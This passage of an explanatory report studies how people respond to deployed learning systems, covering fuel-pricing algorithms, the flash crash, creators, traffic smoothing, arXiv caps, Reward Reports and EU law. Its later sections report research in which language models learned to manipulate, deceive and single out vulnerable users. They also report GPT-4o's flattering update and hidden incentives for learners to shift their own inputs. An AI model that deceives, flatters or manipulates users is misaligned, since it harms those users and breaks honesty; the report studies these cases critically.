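When a company retrains its model on data from its own customers, their responses to the model feed back into it, which didn't happen in the experiments with people. But companies rarely withhold a system from a random group, so researchers studying real deployments have to find their own comparison, such as a town where no petrol station bought the software or the ordinary trading days before a crash.

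### Pricing software at German petrol stations

Since August 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change to a government database, and apps show drivers the new price almost immediately. Some stations set their prices with programs that can use the same data. The Danish company a2i Systems, for example, has described a program that takes in a station's prices and sales, its competitors' prices, and conditions such as weather and traffic. A neural network learns how these relate to the results, and the program sets prices to suit the owner's goal. According to a trade magazine, a2i's software went on sale in Germany in the summer of 2017.

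Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied how such software affects a station's margin, the pump price without tax minus the wholesale price. An earlier draft with the same title (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2021) describes the method in detail and covers 16,027 stations from January 2016 to December 2018.

Stations don't announce that they have bought pricing software, so the researchers inferred adoption from sudden changes in how often a station changed its price, how large those price changes were, and how quickly it reacted to a rival. For each measure, they tested every week as a possible turning point and kept the one with the strongest evidence of a change. They counted a station as an adopter if the turning points for at least two measures fell within four weeks of each other.

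This procedure identified 3,323 stations as adopters, more than half of which changed their habits in the spring or summer of 2017. Stations with a break in how often they changed prices went from an average of six changes a day to nine. Those with a break in reaction time went from 64 minutes to 54. According to a summary by two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, the later version of the study replaced one of the habits, the size of price changes, with reactions to oil prices and local weather, and classified about 20% of stations as adopters.

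Stations that adopted the software tend to be in denser areas with more competitors, and they may have better managers, all of which could affect their margins. A direct comparison showed almost no effect on margins, but this could be because adopters were facing tougher conditions. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's other stations that had adopted, and then measured how margins changed with predicted adoption. A station is more likely to adopt if many others of its brand have done so, because a chain such as Aral or Shell can train its stations to use new technology and help pay for it. The method works only if the brand did nothing else at the same time that affected margins.

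The average margin was about 8.3 cents a litre. The 2021 draft gives the following changes, with 95% confidence intervals calculated from its standard errors.

| Which stations adopted | Change in margin (cents a litre) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| A station with no competitor in its postcode | +0.3 | −0.7 to 1.3 |
| A station with competitors in its postcode | +0.9 | 0.5 to 1.3 |
| One of the two stations in a postcode | −0.8 | −2.4 to 0.8 |
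| Both stations in a postcode | +3.2 | 0.8 to 5.6 |

The increase of 3.2 cents is about 38% of the usual margin, but the interval runs from 10% to 66%. Later figures also vary. Clark and Ershov give almost 40% for markets of two or three stations where all adopted, while MSI (2024), the announcement of a webinar by Ershov, gives 30%. The published abstract confirms that margins in these small markets rise only if every station adopts.

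The draft's evidence that competition matters is weaker for single stations than for pairs. The intervals for stations with and without competitors overlap almost completely, so the difference could be due to chance. Clark and Ershov report a much stronger contrast in the later version.

### Did the programs learn not to compete?

In the draft, margins rose slowly after both stations in a postcode had adopted the software. They were 0.6 cents higher in the first six months (which could be chance), 1.2 cents higher in the next six months, and 3.9 cents higher after a year. Assad and colleagues interpret the delay as a sign of learning, since the Q-learning programs in simulated markets also took a long time to reach high prices. If margins had risen only because the software was bad at competing, they should have been high at first and then fallen as it improved.

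The stations also reacted differently to each other. Once both stations in a pair had adopted, each was 18 percentage points more likely to follow a rival's price cut within five minutes, but no more likely to follow a price increase. In pairs with no adopters, the station that usually charged more undercut its rival on about 10% of days, but this practically stopped when both adopted. A price cut brings a station little extra business if its rival matches it within minutes.

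The faster response to price cuts is partly a result of the method, because the researchers used reaction time to help identify adopters. But the method doesn't explain why stations responded faster only to cuts. When the researchers repeated the analysis without reaction times, the results for margins still held.

The best rival explanation is that both stations used the same supplier. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review that rated an early version of the study as weak positive evidence, notes that most of this software runs on the supplier's servers. One company could then be setting both stations' prices, and neither program would have to learn how the other responds. Margins would rise only when both stations adopted the software, as the study found. Price data alone can't rule this out, which is one reason Clark and Ershov want competition authorities to survey which stations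 use which software.

It isn't certain whose software the stations used. The researchers chose their original markers of adoption to match what a2i promised its customers, but a2i told them it had never been active in Germany. However, Harrington (2024) writes that its software was widely adopted there. If a brand told its managers to check prices more often and avoid price wars, it might look like an adopter in the data and raise its margins without any software. But the results were similar when the researchers left out either Aral or markets with Shell stations, so neither brand's policies alone explain them.

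The small number of markets also weakens the evidence. Of almost 1,300 postcodes with two stations, only about 100 had two adopters by the end of 2018. Most of the increase appeared more than a year after both stations adopted, and researchers could follow even fewer markets for that long.

The learning explanation also depends on what kind of program the stations bought. Assad and colleagues point out that a program can't learn to collude if it only finds the best immediate reply to its rivals' past actions. It has to plan ahead or experiment with prices that lose money in the short run. The published description of a2i's program mentions no such experiments. The study is therefore good evidence that margins rose where both stations changed how they set prices, but weaker evidence that two programs learned to cooperate.

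### The 2010 flash crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, a mutual fund company used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at a rate of 9% of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, whatever the price. It therefore sold faster when others traded more, even if they were trading because the price was collapsing.

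Between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m., the program sold about 35,000 contracts and the price fell rapidly. An automatic safeguard then stopped trading for five seconds, and the price began to recover. By 3:08 p.m. it was nearly back to its starting level. In the meantime, more than 20,000 trades in individual shares and funds had gone through at prices at least 60% above or below those at 2:40.

Trading records from the 2010 flash crash provide little support for Gilbert and colleagues' claim that trading algorithms "fed off each other's optimized policies." Gilbert and colleagues see the crash as a warning about learning agents, and they cite *The Flash Crash* (2017), a study of those records by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues.

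Kirilenko and colleagues had data on every trade in the contract from 3 to 6 May, including which accounts bought and sold. From more than 15,000 accounts, they picked out the ones that traded throughout the day but never held many contracts for long. They classed the 16 most active as high-frequency traders and the rest, about 190 on a typical day, as market makers. The high-frequency traders accounted for 34% of trading volume on the three days before the crash.

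They then compared each group's behaviour during the crash with its behaviour on those three days. On ordinary days, high-frequency traders tended to buy in the same second that the price rose, while market makers tended to buy as it fell. During the 13 minutes of the crash, the relationship between price changes and holdings changed for the market makers, but not significantly for the high-frequency traders.

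If the fastest programs had adapted to each other during the crash, their behaviour should have changed. Their behaviour may have been the result of earlier learning, but four days of records can't show this. The records don't show how any program worked, whether it learned, or what orders it placed that nobody accepted. The test also relies on a single crash of about 800 seconds, so it could have missed a small change.

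A simpler explanation is that investors were selling more contracts than the usual middlemen were willing to hold. High-frequency traders as a group never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and market makers never more than 1,500. As the price fell, investors reducing their holdings that day sold about 34,000 more contracts than investors adding to theirs bought. The price had to fall far enough to attract other buyers, many of whom were probably selling the same shares elsewhere at a higher price. Economists had already shown in theory that a large, sudden sale can cause a crash in this way without bad news or learning.

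High-frequency traders may still have made the crash worse. Shortly before the pause, they sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and the price fell further. Kirilenko and colleagues avoid drawing causal conclusions from such patterns because prices and traders' holdings affect each other.

On the days before the crash, high-frequency traders made 58% of the purchases that used up the last offers at a given price before it rose, but only 15% of the purchases that accepted offers just after the rise. This suggests that they were quick to accept offers that slower traders hadn't yet updated. The pattern was similar on the day of the crash, as we would expect if fast programs kept following the same strategy.

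The selling program responded to trading volume under a fixed rule, which Gilbert and colleagues call control feedback. Its designers had left price out of the rule, so the program couldn't respond to the damage it was causing. The crash shows that programs can produce a large, rapid response outside their specification without learning, but it is poor evidence about how learning agents behave.

### Bloggers and video makers

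Creators publish their work, so their responses are easier to observe than those of trading programs. In September 2007, a large Chinese web portal offered to run ads on bloggers' pages and give the bloggers half the revenue. Monic Sun and Feng Zhu, in *Ad Revenue and Content Commercialization* (2013), studied 4.4 million blog posts. After the scheme began, the share of popular content on participants' blogs rose by about 13 percentage points relative to other blogs. About half this increase came from posts about the stock market, celebrities and salacious subjects. The quality of participants' posts also improved.

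The comparison with other blogs accounts for trends that affected everyone, such as the boom in Chinese shares that year. But bloggers chose whether to join, and those who already planned to write for a larger audience had more reason to sign up. They might have changed topics even without the money. This is the most plausible alternative explanation for the change.

*Advertising and Content Differentiation* (Kerkhof, 2024) reports an effect in the opposite direction on YouTube. Creators could put several ad breaks in a video only if it lasted at least ten minutes. Kerkhof used this rule to analyze about a million videos and found that more advertising made creators 20 percentage points less likely to copy popular content. Viewers who dislike ads can easily find another video on a popular subject but have fewer alternatives to an unusual one, so a creator who shows more ads may do better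 with a less crowded subject.

Both responses make sense, so it can be hard to predict what creators will do from their incentives alone. A designer who knew only that creators earned more from popular videos would have expected YouTube to look like the Chinese portal. To predict the difference, the designer would also have needed to know how easily viewers could switch to a competitor and how much they disliked ads.

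These studies concern changes in pay. A well-known example of a change in ranking comes from Facebook, which in 2018 began to favour posts that prompted more interaction between users. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that a Polish political party had told Facebook that, by its social media team's estimate, the change had led it to increase the share of negative posts in its output from half to 80%. The estimate had no comparison group, and the several elections Poland held in 2018 and 2019 could also have made its politics more negative.

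A platform could get better evidence by changing its ranking for a random group of creators, but the result can still mislead because creators compete for the same viewers. Suppose a site promotes half of its creators, who respond by making 10% more videos, while the others lose viewers and make 10% fewer. The experiment shows a difference of 20 percentage points between the groups, but the total number of videos hasn't changed. To measure the effect of changing the ranking for everyone, researchers would need to compare groups of creators that don't share an audience.

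### A hundred cars near Nashville

Heavy traffic often moves in waves. One driver brakes slightly, the next brakes harder, and some distance behind them the traffic stops. In November 2022, CIRCLES, a group of universities, carmakers and public agencies, tested whether a few automated cars could smooth out these waves. The group put 100 cars with modified cruise control into the morning rush hour on a stretch of Interstate 24 near Nashville where cameras recorded the traffic.

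The cruise control had learned its policy in simulations based on earlier traffic data from the same road. It kept a slightly larger gap than most drivers, so the car could slow down gently when the traffic ahead braked. Its reward counted the fuel used by human drivers behind it as well as its own, so the designers had included part of the human response in the specification. This is the reverse of the thought experiment in which self-driving cars minimise their own travel time and make the road worse for everyone else.

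In *Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025), Nathan Lichtlé and colleagues report a trend towards energy savings of 15–20% around the controlled cars. They estimated fuel use from the cars' movements on video and found that human drivers tended to use less fuel the closer they were behind a controlled car. They caution that precise measurements are hard to get from so much camera footage.

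Most of this response was probably not strategic. A driver behind a steadily moving car tends to drive more steadily too, perhaps without noticing anything unusual about it. But a gap large enough to absorb a slowdown also encourages drivers in the next lane to move into it. When one does, the automated car has to fall back to make a new gap, which can slow the drivers behind. The designers limited the gap partly for this reason, since a car optimized only for smooth driving might leave far too much room.

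Lane changes also make the fuel savings harder to interpret. Impatient drivers may overtake a car that leaves a large gap, so those who stay behind it may be calmer drivers who would have used less fuel anyway. The traffic near a controlled car could also have been lighter for unrelated reasons. A stronger test would switch the system on and off at random times and compare all the traffic on the road, including drivers who changed lanes.

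The test lasted only a few days, so few drivers would have had time to learn how the cars behaved. If such cars became common, regular commuters might learn to recognise them and move into the gaps they leave. The smoothing effect could then weaken without any change to the cars' software.

### A flood of scientific papers

Websites that publish research before peer review have recently had to change their rules because of AI. The largest, arXiv, relies on volunteers to check submissions. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) gives these monthly totals.

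| Month | Submissions |
|---|---|
| September 2016 | 9,869 |
| September 2024 | 20,569 |
| September 2026 | 40,363 |

Submissions to arXiv took eight years to double, then two years to double again. If they had kept growing at the earlier rate of about 10% a year, arXiv would have received about 24,700 in September 2026, nearly 16,000 fewer than it did. That month's submissions led to almost 9,000 requests for help from staff and moderators.

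The timing suggests that AI tools are responsible, but there is no comparison group of researchers without access to them. The best rival explanation is that more people are doing research, especially on AI itself. 闻乐 (2026), a Chinese news report on the announcement, notes that submissions to arXiv's artificial intelligence section grew more than sixfold in two years. Some of that growth would have happened even if nobody had used AI to write a paper. However, Boboris reports that submissions per author have also risen sharply on research sites in general. Growth in the number of researchers would not by itself cause this, so it is better evidence of AI's effect than the monthly totals.

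It is less clear how much of the extra output is worth having. According to 闻乐, arXiv complained of narrow papers with little content and of "salami papers", in which authors split one piece of research across several papers. Avasthi (2026), who opposes arXiv's new limits, argues that AI and automated laboratories let scientists get from a question to a result in days instead of months. Low-content papers and faster research could both be contributing, and we can't tell from the number of submissions which has contributed more.

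Several institutions responded by changing their rules. SocArXiv, a similar site for the social sciences, stopped accepting most papers about AI for about three months from November 2025, according to its director (Cohen, 2026). In May 2026, Cole (2026) reported that arXiv would ban researchers for a year if they submitted AI slop. On 1 October, arXiv limited each person to two submissions a month. Boboris calls this a stopgap while arXiv improves its procedures and works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

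The cap gives authors a reason to be more selective, because rejected papers count towards the limit and a weak paper can take the place of a better one. Splitting one study into three papers would also exceed a month's allowance. But the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out that the limit applies to whoever submits a paper, not to all its authors, and predicted that large collaborations would take turns submitting. A group that submitted six papers from one account in September could submit six in October from three accounts.

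arXiv received 42,152 submissions in October, the first month under the cap, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). This was 4% more than in September, but because October is a day longer, the daily average rose by only about 1%. There might have been more submissions without the cap, so the total doesn't show that it had no effect. The total also doesn't show how many authors got around the limit. If most authors were already submitting no more than two papers a month, the cap wouldn't have affected them.

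Data on individual accounts could help answer this. If collaborators are taking turns submitting, people who used to leave submission to a prolific co-author should have started submitting papers themselves. Researchers could also compare fields where many people used to exceed the cap with fields where almost nobody did. If the cap works, submissions should slow more in the first group.

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, chose different rules for its 2027 meeting. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), its programme committee says AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each author may submit at most five papers, and each paper must come with a video in which an author explains it. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names. Authors and reviewers may both use AI.

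The limit applies to authors, so a group can't avoid it by changing who submits the paper. The video takes time to prepare and may expose an author who doesn't understand the work, and publication puts that author's reputation at risk. In terms of strategic classification, the conference has added more effort and risk to a poor submission than to a good one.

Even so, the conference's public list had 1,665 submissions in November 2026, up from about 800 for each of the previous two meetings. As with arXiv, nobody knows how many there would have been under the old rules. We also can't tell from the count whether the videos improved the quality of submissions or only gave authors another task to complete with AI.

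### Which comparisons are most convincing

The cases differ greatly in how well they separate the response to a system from other changes. They are listed from strongest to weakest.

| Case | Main comparison | Main rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Petrol stations | Local markets where none, one or both stations adopted | A shared supplier or a change in brand policy |
| Creators | Blogs inside and outside a payment scheme; videos with different scope for ads | Creators who chose to change for other reasons |
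| Interstate 24 | Drivers at different distances behind a controlled car | Lighter traffic or calmer drivers near those cars |
| Flash crash | The same groups of traders on the three previous days | A sale too large for the market, with no learning |
| Academic publishing | The same institutions before and after | Growth in research, and trends that began before the new rules |

The petrol study comes first because its explanation can be checked in several ways. A general rise in fuel margins would have affected stations everywhere, and a benefit from better forecasting should have appeared even when only one station adopted the software. But the researchers had to guess which stations used it. The creator studies come second because the incentives came from payment rules, so they are less direct evidence about learning systems. They do have better information about who faced which incentive,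 and Kerkhof's use of the ten-minute rule partly addresses the problem of choice.

The designers of the system in the Interstate 24 test knew exactly where and when it was running, information the petrol study lacked. The test ranks third only because the drivers near the controlled cars were not a random sample. Repeating it with random on and off periods could move it to first.

The trading records are the most detailed data, but they cover only one crash, and the explanation that fits them best doesn't require learning. Academic publishing comes last because AI tools became available to almost everyone at about the same time, and arXiv's cap applied to every field from the same day.

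## Proposals for documenting and limiting exo-feedback

Researchers had to guess which German petrol stations used pricing software, although the stations' owners knew when they had switched it on and what goal they had given it. If companies recorded these facts at the start and kept notes on what happened next, it would be easier to tell a response to a system from an unrelated trend. Gilbert and colleagues proposed such a record, the Reward Report, in the white paper that introduced exo-feedback.

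### Ignoring the response or optimising for it

A designer can leave people's responses out of the system's objective. The system then has no explicit incentive to influence anyone, but the designer finds out about the responses only after they have changed the data. The designer can instead include the responses in the objective, for example by giving the system a longer planning horizon. The responses are then less likely to surprise the designer, but the system can earn more reward by changing what people do.

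The white paper mentions research on recommenders that look far enough ahead to learn what keeps video makers on a platform. Such a recommender might send viewers to a promising newcomer who would otherwise give up. It might also serve the same objective by learning which video makers will keep working for a tiny audience and sending them fewer viewers. Gilbert and colleagues warn that platforms already cause compulsive use and manipulation through sheer scale, and that these harms could get worse once people's decisions about what to post and whom to follow become part of the specification.

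We can't use accuracy to decide which option is better. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works on performative prediction, gives two medical examples. When a model predicts that a patient is likely to return to hospital, staff may arrange extra care that prevents the return, which benefits the patient but makes the prediction wrong. Doctors may also withdraw life-saving treatment from a patient because a model predicts that the patient will die. If the patient then dies, the prediction was correct but may have caused the death.

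Fybish and Susnjak also report the philosopher Donal Khosrowi's objections to two simple policies. Counteracting every effect of a prediction would give up benefits such as the prevented hospital stay, while welcoming the effects could let the designers' values shape a model until its predictions lose credibility. For credit scoring, Fybish and Susnjak instead recommend building the model around the result people want, such as borrowers' financial health. Someone still has to choose that result, and proving that the model achieves it may take an expensive trial.

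### Incentives that designers didn't intend

A system may learn to exploit the response even if its designers leave it out of the objective. In 2020, David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike described hidden incentives for auto-induced distributional shift, where a learner can gain by changing its own future inputs, although its designers never meant to reward that.

One of their tests was a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent in effect plays against its own past. Cooperating lowers the agent's reward now but raises it by more at the next step. The agents were supposed to maximise only the immediate reward, so they should always have defected. But when the researchers added an outer loop that compared several learners over longer periods and copied the more successful ones, some learners began to cooperate, because the loop tended to copy those that had improved their own future conditions.

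A company could build such a loop by accident. Suppose its engineers train every recommender only to predict the next click, but run several versions for three months and keep the one that predicts best. A version that happens to narrow its users' tastes makes those users easier to predict, so the engineers are more likely to keep it.

Krueger and co-authors removed learners' incentive to change their environment by moving them between copies of it, so that each learner inherited conditions that another had created. On a real platform, the copies would be groups of users, and the method would work only if those groups had little influence on each other. Recommenders could also still change users' tastes, although they would no longer gain from it.

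In 2024, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate and deceive users who rewarded this. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving well with everyone else. Using another language model to screen the training data helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others. The experiment shows that a model can learn to target vulnerable users, but because the users were simulated, it does not show how many real people would be vulnerable.

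In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users too much. The company said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. Trials with a small share of users had looked positive, as we would expect if the users being flattered were also the ones judging the update.

### Sorting systems by strength and impact

Few companies could study every model this closely, so Fybish and Susnjak offer a way to decide which ones need attention. They rate a system's performative strength, which is how much deploying it changes the data it later learns from, and its performative impact, which is how serious the consequences of that change are. Impact doesn't include the importance of the prediction itself. A hurricane forecast can save many lives, but it doesn't alter the hurricane, so its performative impact is negligible.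 They give one example for each combination of strength and impact.

| | Low impact | Medium impact | High impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low strength | Earthquake aftershocks | Shops' stock forecasts | A single use of a market loophole |
| Medium strength | Music recommendations | Online shop recommendations | Risk scores that judges consult on bail |
| High strength | Characters in a computer game | Surge pricing for taxis | Credit scoring |

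For weak effects with low or medium impact, they recommend ordinary monitoring. For medium or strong effects with low impact, they consider automatic retraining safe. For anything with high impact, they want people to redesign and oversee the system, however weak the effect. Their written definitions of these zones don't cover online shops or surge pricing, although they suggest algorithmic strategies for both.

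Fybish and Susnjak acknowledge that the ratings are subjective, but some of the ratings they give are doubtful. They rate stock forecasts as medium impact because a bad forecast leaves a shop with spoiled goods or empty shelves. That loss comes from an inaccurate prediction, not from the forecast changing demand, so their definition should exclude it. They rate music recommendations as low impact because they consider only the listener. A musician who depends on the service for income and changes style to suit it might rate the impact much higher. The matrix is a reasonable way to start a discussion, but a company that overlooks the people who supply its content will put its system in the wrong cell.

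### What goes into a Reward Report

A Reward Report describes what a system is optimising, why its designers chose that goal and what has happened since they deployed it. Gilbert and colleagues divide it into six parts.

| Part | What the designers record |
|---|---|
| System details | Who runs the system, when its reward function applies and whom to contact |
| Optimisation intent | The goal, the reason for using a learning system, the metrics in the reward, other metrics to watch and known failures |
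| Institutional interface | Whose role the system takes over, whom it affects and how they can contest its decisions |
| Implementation | The reward formula, the data, how often the model retrains and which changes in the world the specification leaves out |
| Evaluation | Tests before and after release, and how well the earlier tests predict real behaviour |
| System maintenance | When to review the report, what triggers an early review and a log of changes |

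Exo-feedback belongs most directly in the implementation part, where designers state which dynamics they left outside the system and whether reality has differed from their assumptions. The metrics they monitor can also reveal a response that the reward does not measure.

An update trigger is an event serious enough to reopen the report before its next scheduled review, such as a metric crossing a safety threshold or a demand from a group that can require an audit. For an imaginary traffic system, Gilbert and colleagues list collisions and near misses, new local laws, a change in the mix of automated cars on the road, and any mismatch between earlier reports and what the system does.

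"Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning" presents the changelog as the main difference between a Reward Report and other documentation. A model card, the best-known alternative, describes a trained model at one point in time. The standard example is a card for a program that detects smiles in photographs, which lists the program's error rates for people of different ages and genders. An engineer can use the card to decide whether the program suits another product. A Reward Report covers one deployment in one setting, and its authors write part of it before release.

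Gilbert and colleagues argue that issuing a new model card with every update would not be enough. Model cards don't record why designers chose a learning method, what they expected it to do or what evidence would prove them wrong. Without a record of those expectations, a later reader can see that the error rate rose but can't tell which assumption failed.

### A changelog for an imaginary motorway exit

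In the traffic example, a learning system is meant to prevent waves of stop-and-go traffic by advising automated cars near a motorway exit in Oakland, California. Gilbert and colleagues invented a history for this system to show how the log is supposed to work.

| Date | Entry |
|---|---|
| January 2021 | The system goes live, and officials agree to review it about every six weeks |
| February | Designers extend the planning horizon from 500 to 800 metres of road because the system performs worse than in simulation |
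| April | Officials find that the system holds back diesel vehicles, and they begin to track diesel traffic |
| May | Diesel traffic and congestion at the exit have fallen significantly |
| June | Residents complain about diesel vehicles on their streets, and officials consult the log and find the cause |

Nobody foresaw that diesel drivers would reroute through a residential area, but the April entry helped officials explain it within weeks. The officials set up a task force with the drivers to find a remedy.

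The example also shows how a log can fail. The drivers' response was visible in May, when diesel traffic at the exit fell, but nobody asked where the vehicles had gone. Anyone who looked only at the exit would have seen less congestion as an improvement. The officials made the connection only because residents complained, so a response that harmed people less able to complain might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

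### The BlenderBot 3 report

Gilbert and colleagues also wrote a report on a real system, BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022. They used public documents and corresponded with its designers. The bot searched the internet, remembered earlier conversations and let users rate each message with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Meta planned to use the ratings in later training, after a classifier filtered out people who seemed to be trying to corrupt the bot.

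This filter is the clearest source of exo-feedback in the report. The report raises the question of how Meta will update the filter as hostile users learn to avoid detection. These users are much like the spammers in strategic classification. If they get past the filter, their ratings will help train the next version.

Exo-feedback can also trigger an update. The authors suggest that a public scandal could prompt a new report, as might have happened with Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which users tricked into repeating offensive statements. They note that Meta's team had not set such a trigger by January 2023. In the main text, they describe Meta's plan to release conversation data to researchers as constructive exo-feedback, because other people's discoveries could make later systems safer.

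The template's most direct question is about the dynamics left outside the system, and the report's answer is disappointing. It mentions only personal computers, an "online environment" and the lack of a way to connect the bot to other software. The next entry, on how to measure the reward and observations, is blank. The report notes that the bot's replies can draw on anything people post online, but it doesn't mention that someone might publish pages to influence the bot.

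The report is more useful on the quality of the ratings. Users reacted positively to about 4% of the largest model's messages, and marked about 1% as off topic and 1% as nonsensical or incorrect. The report suggests that people rated only exceptionally good or bad replies, so the bot may have been much worse than the ratings implied. The paid testers' conversations were only 15 messages long, too short to reveal habits that might develop over weeks of use.

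As of January 2023, the changelog contained no updates to BlenderBot 3. The example therefore shows which questions a Reward Report can raise about a real product, but it doesn't test whether keeping a log reveals exo-feedback as it develops.

### Documenting what nobody foresees

The main objection to Reward Reports is that designers can't document a response they don't foresee. Lambert and colleagues accept that exo-feedback is hard to predict, so they propose repeated reports. In these, designers should record how the system, its setting and neighbouring systems change, so that they can document a response after it appears.

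This reply works only if the designers collect data that would reveal the response. MovieLens, a film recommendation site that the University of Minnesota has run since 1997, records when a user rates a film but not when the user watched it, so researchers often can't tell whether a recommendation came first. In their report on the site, Gilbert and colleagues judge that changes in taste probably have outside causes. That is plausible for a small site, but they concede that the data are too coarse to detect feedback.

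Better detection has its own drawbacks. Fybish and Susnjak describe hold-out sets, in which a company keeps some people outside the model's influence and compares them with everyone else. In medicine, this could deny patients useful care. The comparison can also be misleading when people in the two groups compete, as video makers do for viewers. Another method can distinguish the model's effects from outside drift, but it requires the company to misclassify some cases on purpose.

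Recording a response afterwards also helps little if nobody can reverse it. A company can retrain a recommender in days, but a city can't quickly undo streets it has rebuilt for self-driving cars. When a change is hard to reverse, designers need to release the system slowly or in a small area, so that an unexpected response does limited damage before anyone records it.

The BlenderBot 3 report recommends that designers write down what they expect before each change and compare this with what happens. This may be the most useful answer to the objection. Designers don't have to foresee the response, because if their forecast fails, they know to look for one. If many companies kept such records, researchers could also measure how often designers predict exo-feedback correctly.

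### Three demands for systems with several learners

The white paper sets further conditions for companies that train several agents together. These companies should show that the set-up is viable, given what people know about the domain and how well simpler methods perform. They should contain losses, so that a failure can't spread through a market, a road network or a social media site. They should also specify the number, type and range of the simulated environments, so that regulators can check how the agents behave.

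Gilbert and colleagues admit that the theory of the time couldn't support these demands. The reflexivity threshold that Mahrous and Di Pietro published in 2026 helps only in part. It gives a condition under which disturbances die out, but nobody has checked that condition in a deployed system. It also covers only learners that refit to the latest data, not agents that anticipate each other.

Meeting the condition also does not guarantee that losses stay small, because a disturbance can grow a great deal before it dies out, as in the one-way chain of video sites. To contain losses, a regulator would need a limit on the damage done before then.

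In the simulations, the behaviour of pricing agents depended heavily on their information and their competitors. A company that tests its agents in one market, against copies of themselves, has therefore shown little about how they will behave elsewhere. Regulators could make the demand for test environments more precise by requiring tests with different competitors, different information and agents from other developers.

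Some limits, such as the automatic pause in trading during the 2010 flash crash, work without any forecast of how agents will respond. But a limit can also move the damage. The white paper describes a 2016 blackout in South Australia, where a storm and low wind output cut the power supply. The state's grid drew more power from the neighbouring state and overloaded the connection between them. The overload isolated South Australia, and its whole grid failed. Designers therefore need to consider what happens to the people inside a ring-fence as well as those outside it.

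### Adoption since 2023

Few people seem to have taken up Reward Reports. On the project's undated website, Gilbert and colleagues advertise for interns to help write more reports and say many questions remain about how the framework applies to different systems. Hugging Face's *Deep RL Course documentation* introduces the idea to students. No large company appears to have published and maintained a Reward Report for its own products. By contrast, *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed about 32,000 model cards.

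The idea of documenting feedback has spread a little further than the format. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) proposes an "evidence card" because existing cards lack the documentation of feedback and long-run consequences that medical systems need. Researchers would list every part of the reward, test how the system performs under plausible changes in its environment, and state the most advanced kind of trial it has reached. The kind of trial matters for exo-feedback because a silent deployment, in which nobody acts on the system's recommendations, can't show how doctors and patients would respond to them.

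No published study appears to have tested whether Reward Reports prevent harm. The closest to an evaluation is *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (Mehta, Rogers and Gilbert, 2023), which concludes that Reward Reports fall short of tracking performance on key metrics over time. The paper is not an independent assessment, because Gilbert co-created the format. It proposes sorting users' comments into standard measures, such as accuracy, bias and toxicity, and adding the results to each new report.

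That would make reports easier to compare, but it could miss exo-feedback. A recommender could score well on accuracy and toxicity while video makers stopped covering unusual subjects. A useful report would also track how the people around the system behave, such as what they post or which roads they take.

Mehta and colleagues also cite environmental impact statements as a warning. American agencies have had to write them for major projects since 1970, but the statements often became justifications for a project instead of a way to hold its planners to their predictions. The law required agencies to answer every public comment, which opened their decisions to scrutiny but became a heavy burden. One project in 2020 drew about 59,000 comments. Evidence on AI documentation in general is also mixed, according to a research summary in The Living Library's *Improving Governance Outcomes Through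 AI Documentation*.

Companies have reasons not to write candid reports. Publishing a reward formula shows people how to exploit it, as happened in the Kenyan experiment with disclosed rules. A company could reduce this risk by showing the formula only to a regulator, but then the people affected couldn't check it. Gilbert and colleagues also expect the reports to make harms more foreseeable, which would make negligence easier for injured people to prove. That would help victims, but it gives companies a reason to describe risks vaguely or write nothing.

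### What the law requires

If companies won't keep such records voluntarily, the law could require them to. Gilbert and colleagues associate exo-feedback with administrative law, which governs how public agencies use their powers, because agencies have to protect a domain in situations legislators didn't foresee. For example, a company that took control of a city's traffic lights might have to answer freedom-of-information requests as a public body does.

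Early official assessments asked for little of the relevant information. Mehta and colleagues examined a completed Canadian questionnaire for a tool that assessed employee reviews. Most of the questions were yes-or-no. The questionnaire asked whether the designers had a process for unexpected impacts, but not which design choices might cause them. China required companies to describe their algorithms in short answers. Two researchers who read part of the filing for Weibo, a social media site, concluded that an outsider could have guessed its contents.

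The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets requirements for systems it classes as high-risk, which include many used in hiring and credit scoring. Article 15 requires providers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, which the Act calls feedback loops. Article 72 requires providers of all high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on each system's performance throughout its lifetime and, where relevant, to analyse how it interacts with other AI systems.

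These duties cover only part of exo-feedback. The clause on feedback loops wouldn't apply to a fixed scoring rule that people learn to game, like the poverty formula in Colombia. The monitoring duty, which is meant to check that a system still complies with the Act, might reveal that such a rule had become less accurate. But a provider could report the decline without finding out whether applicants' behaviour or a recession had caused it. If a system stayed accurate by steering people's behaviour, its performance data might show no problem.

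The Act originally set August 2026 as the start of most duties for high-risk systems. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them, to as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring.

Social media recommenders aren't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, but the EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 covers those on the largest platforms. These platforms must assess the risks their services pose to society at least once a year, and before launching features likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The assessment must consider recommender algorithms and effects on matters such as elections, children and mental health. This requirement is closer to exo-feedback than a duty to monitor accuracy would be, because it concerns how a system affects the people around it. But the law doesn't specifically require platforms to log each change to a ranking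 algorithm along with the responses they expected and observed.
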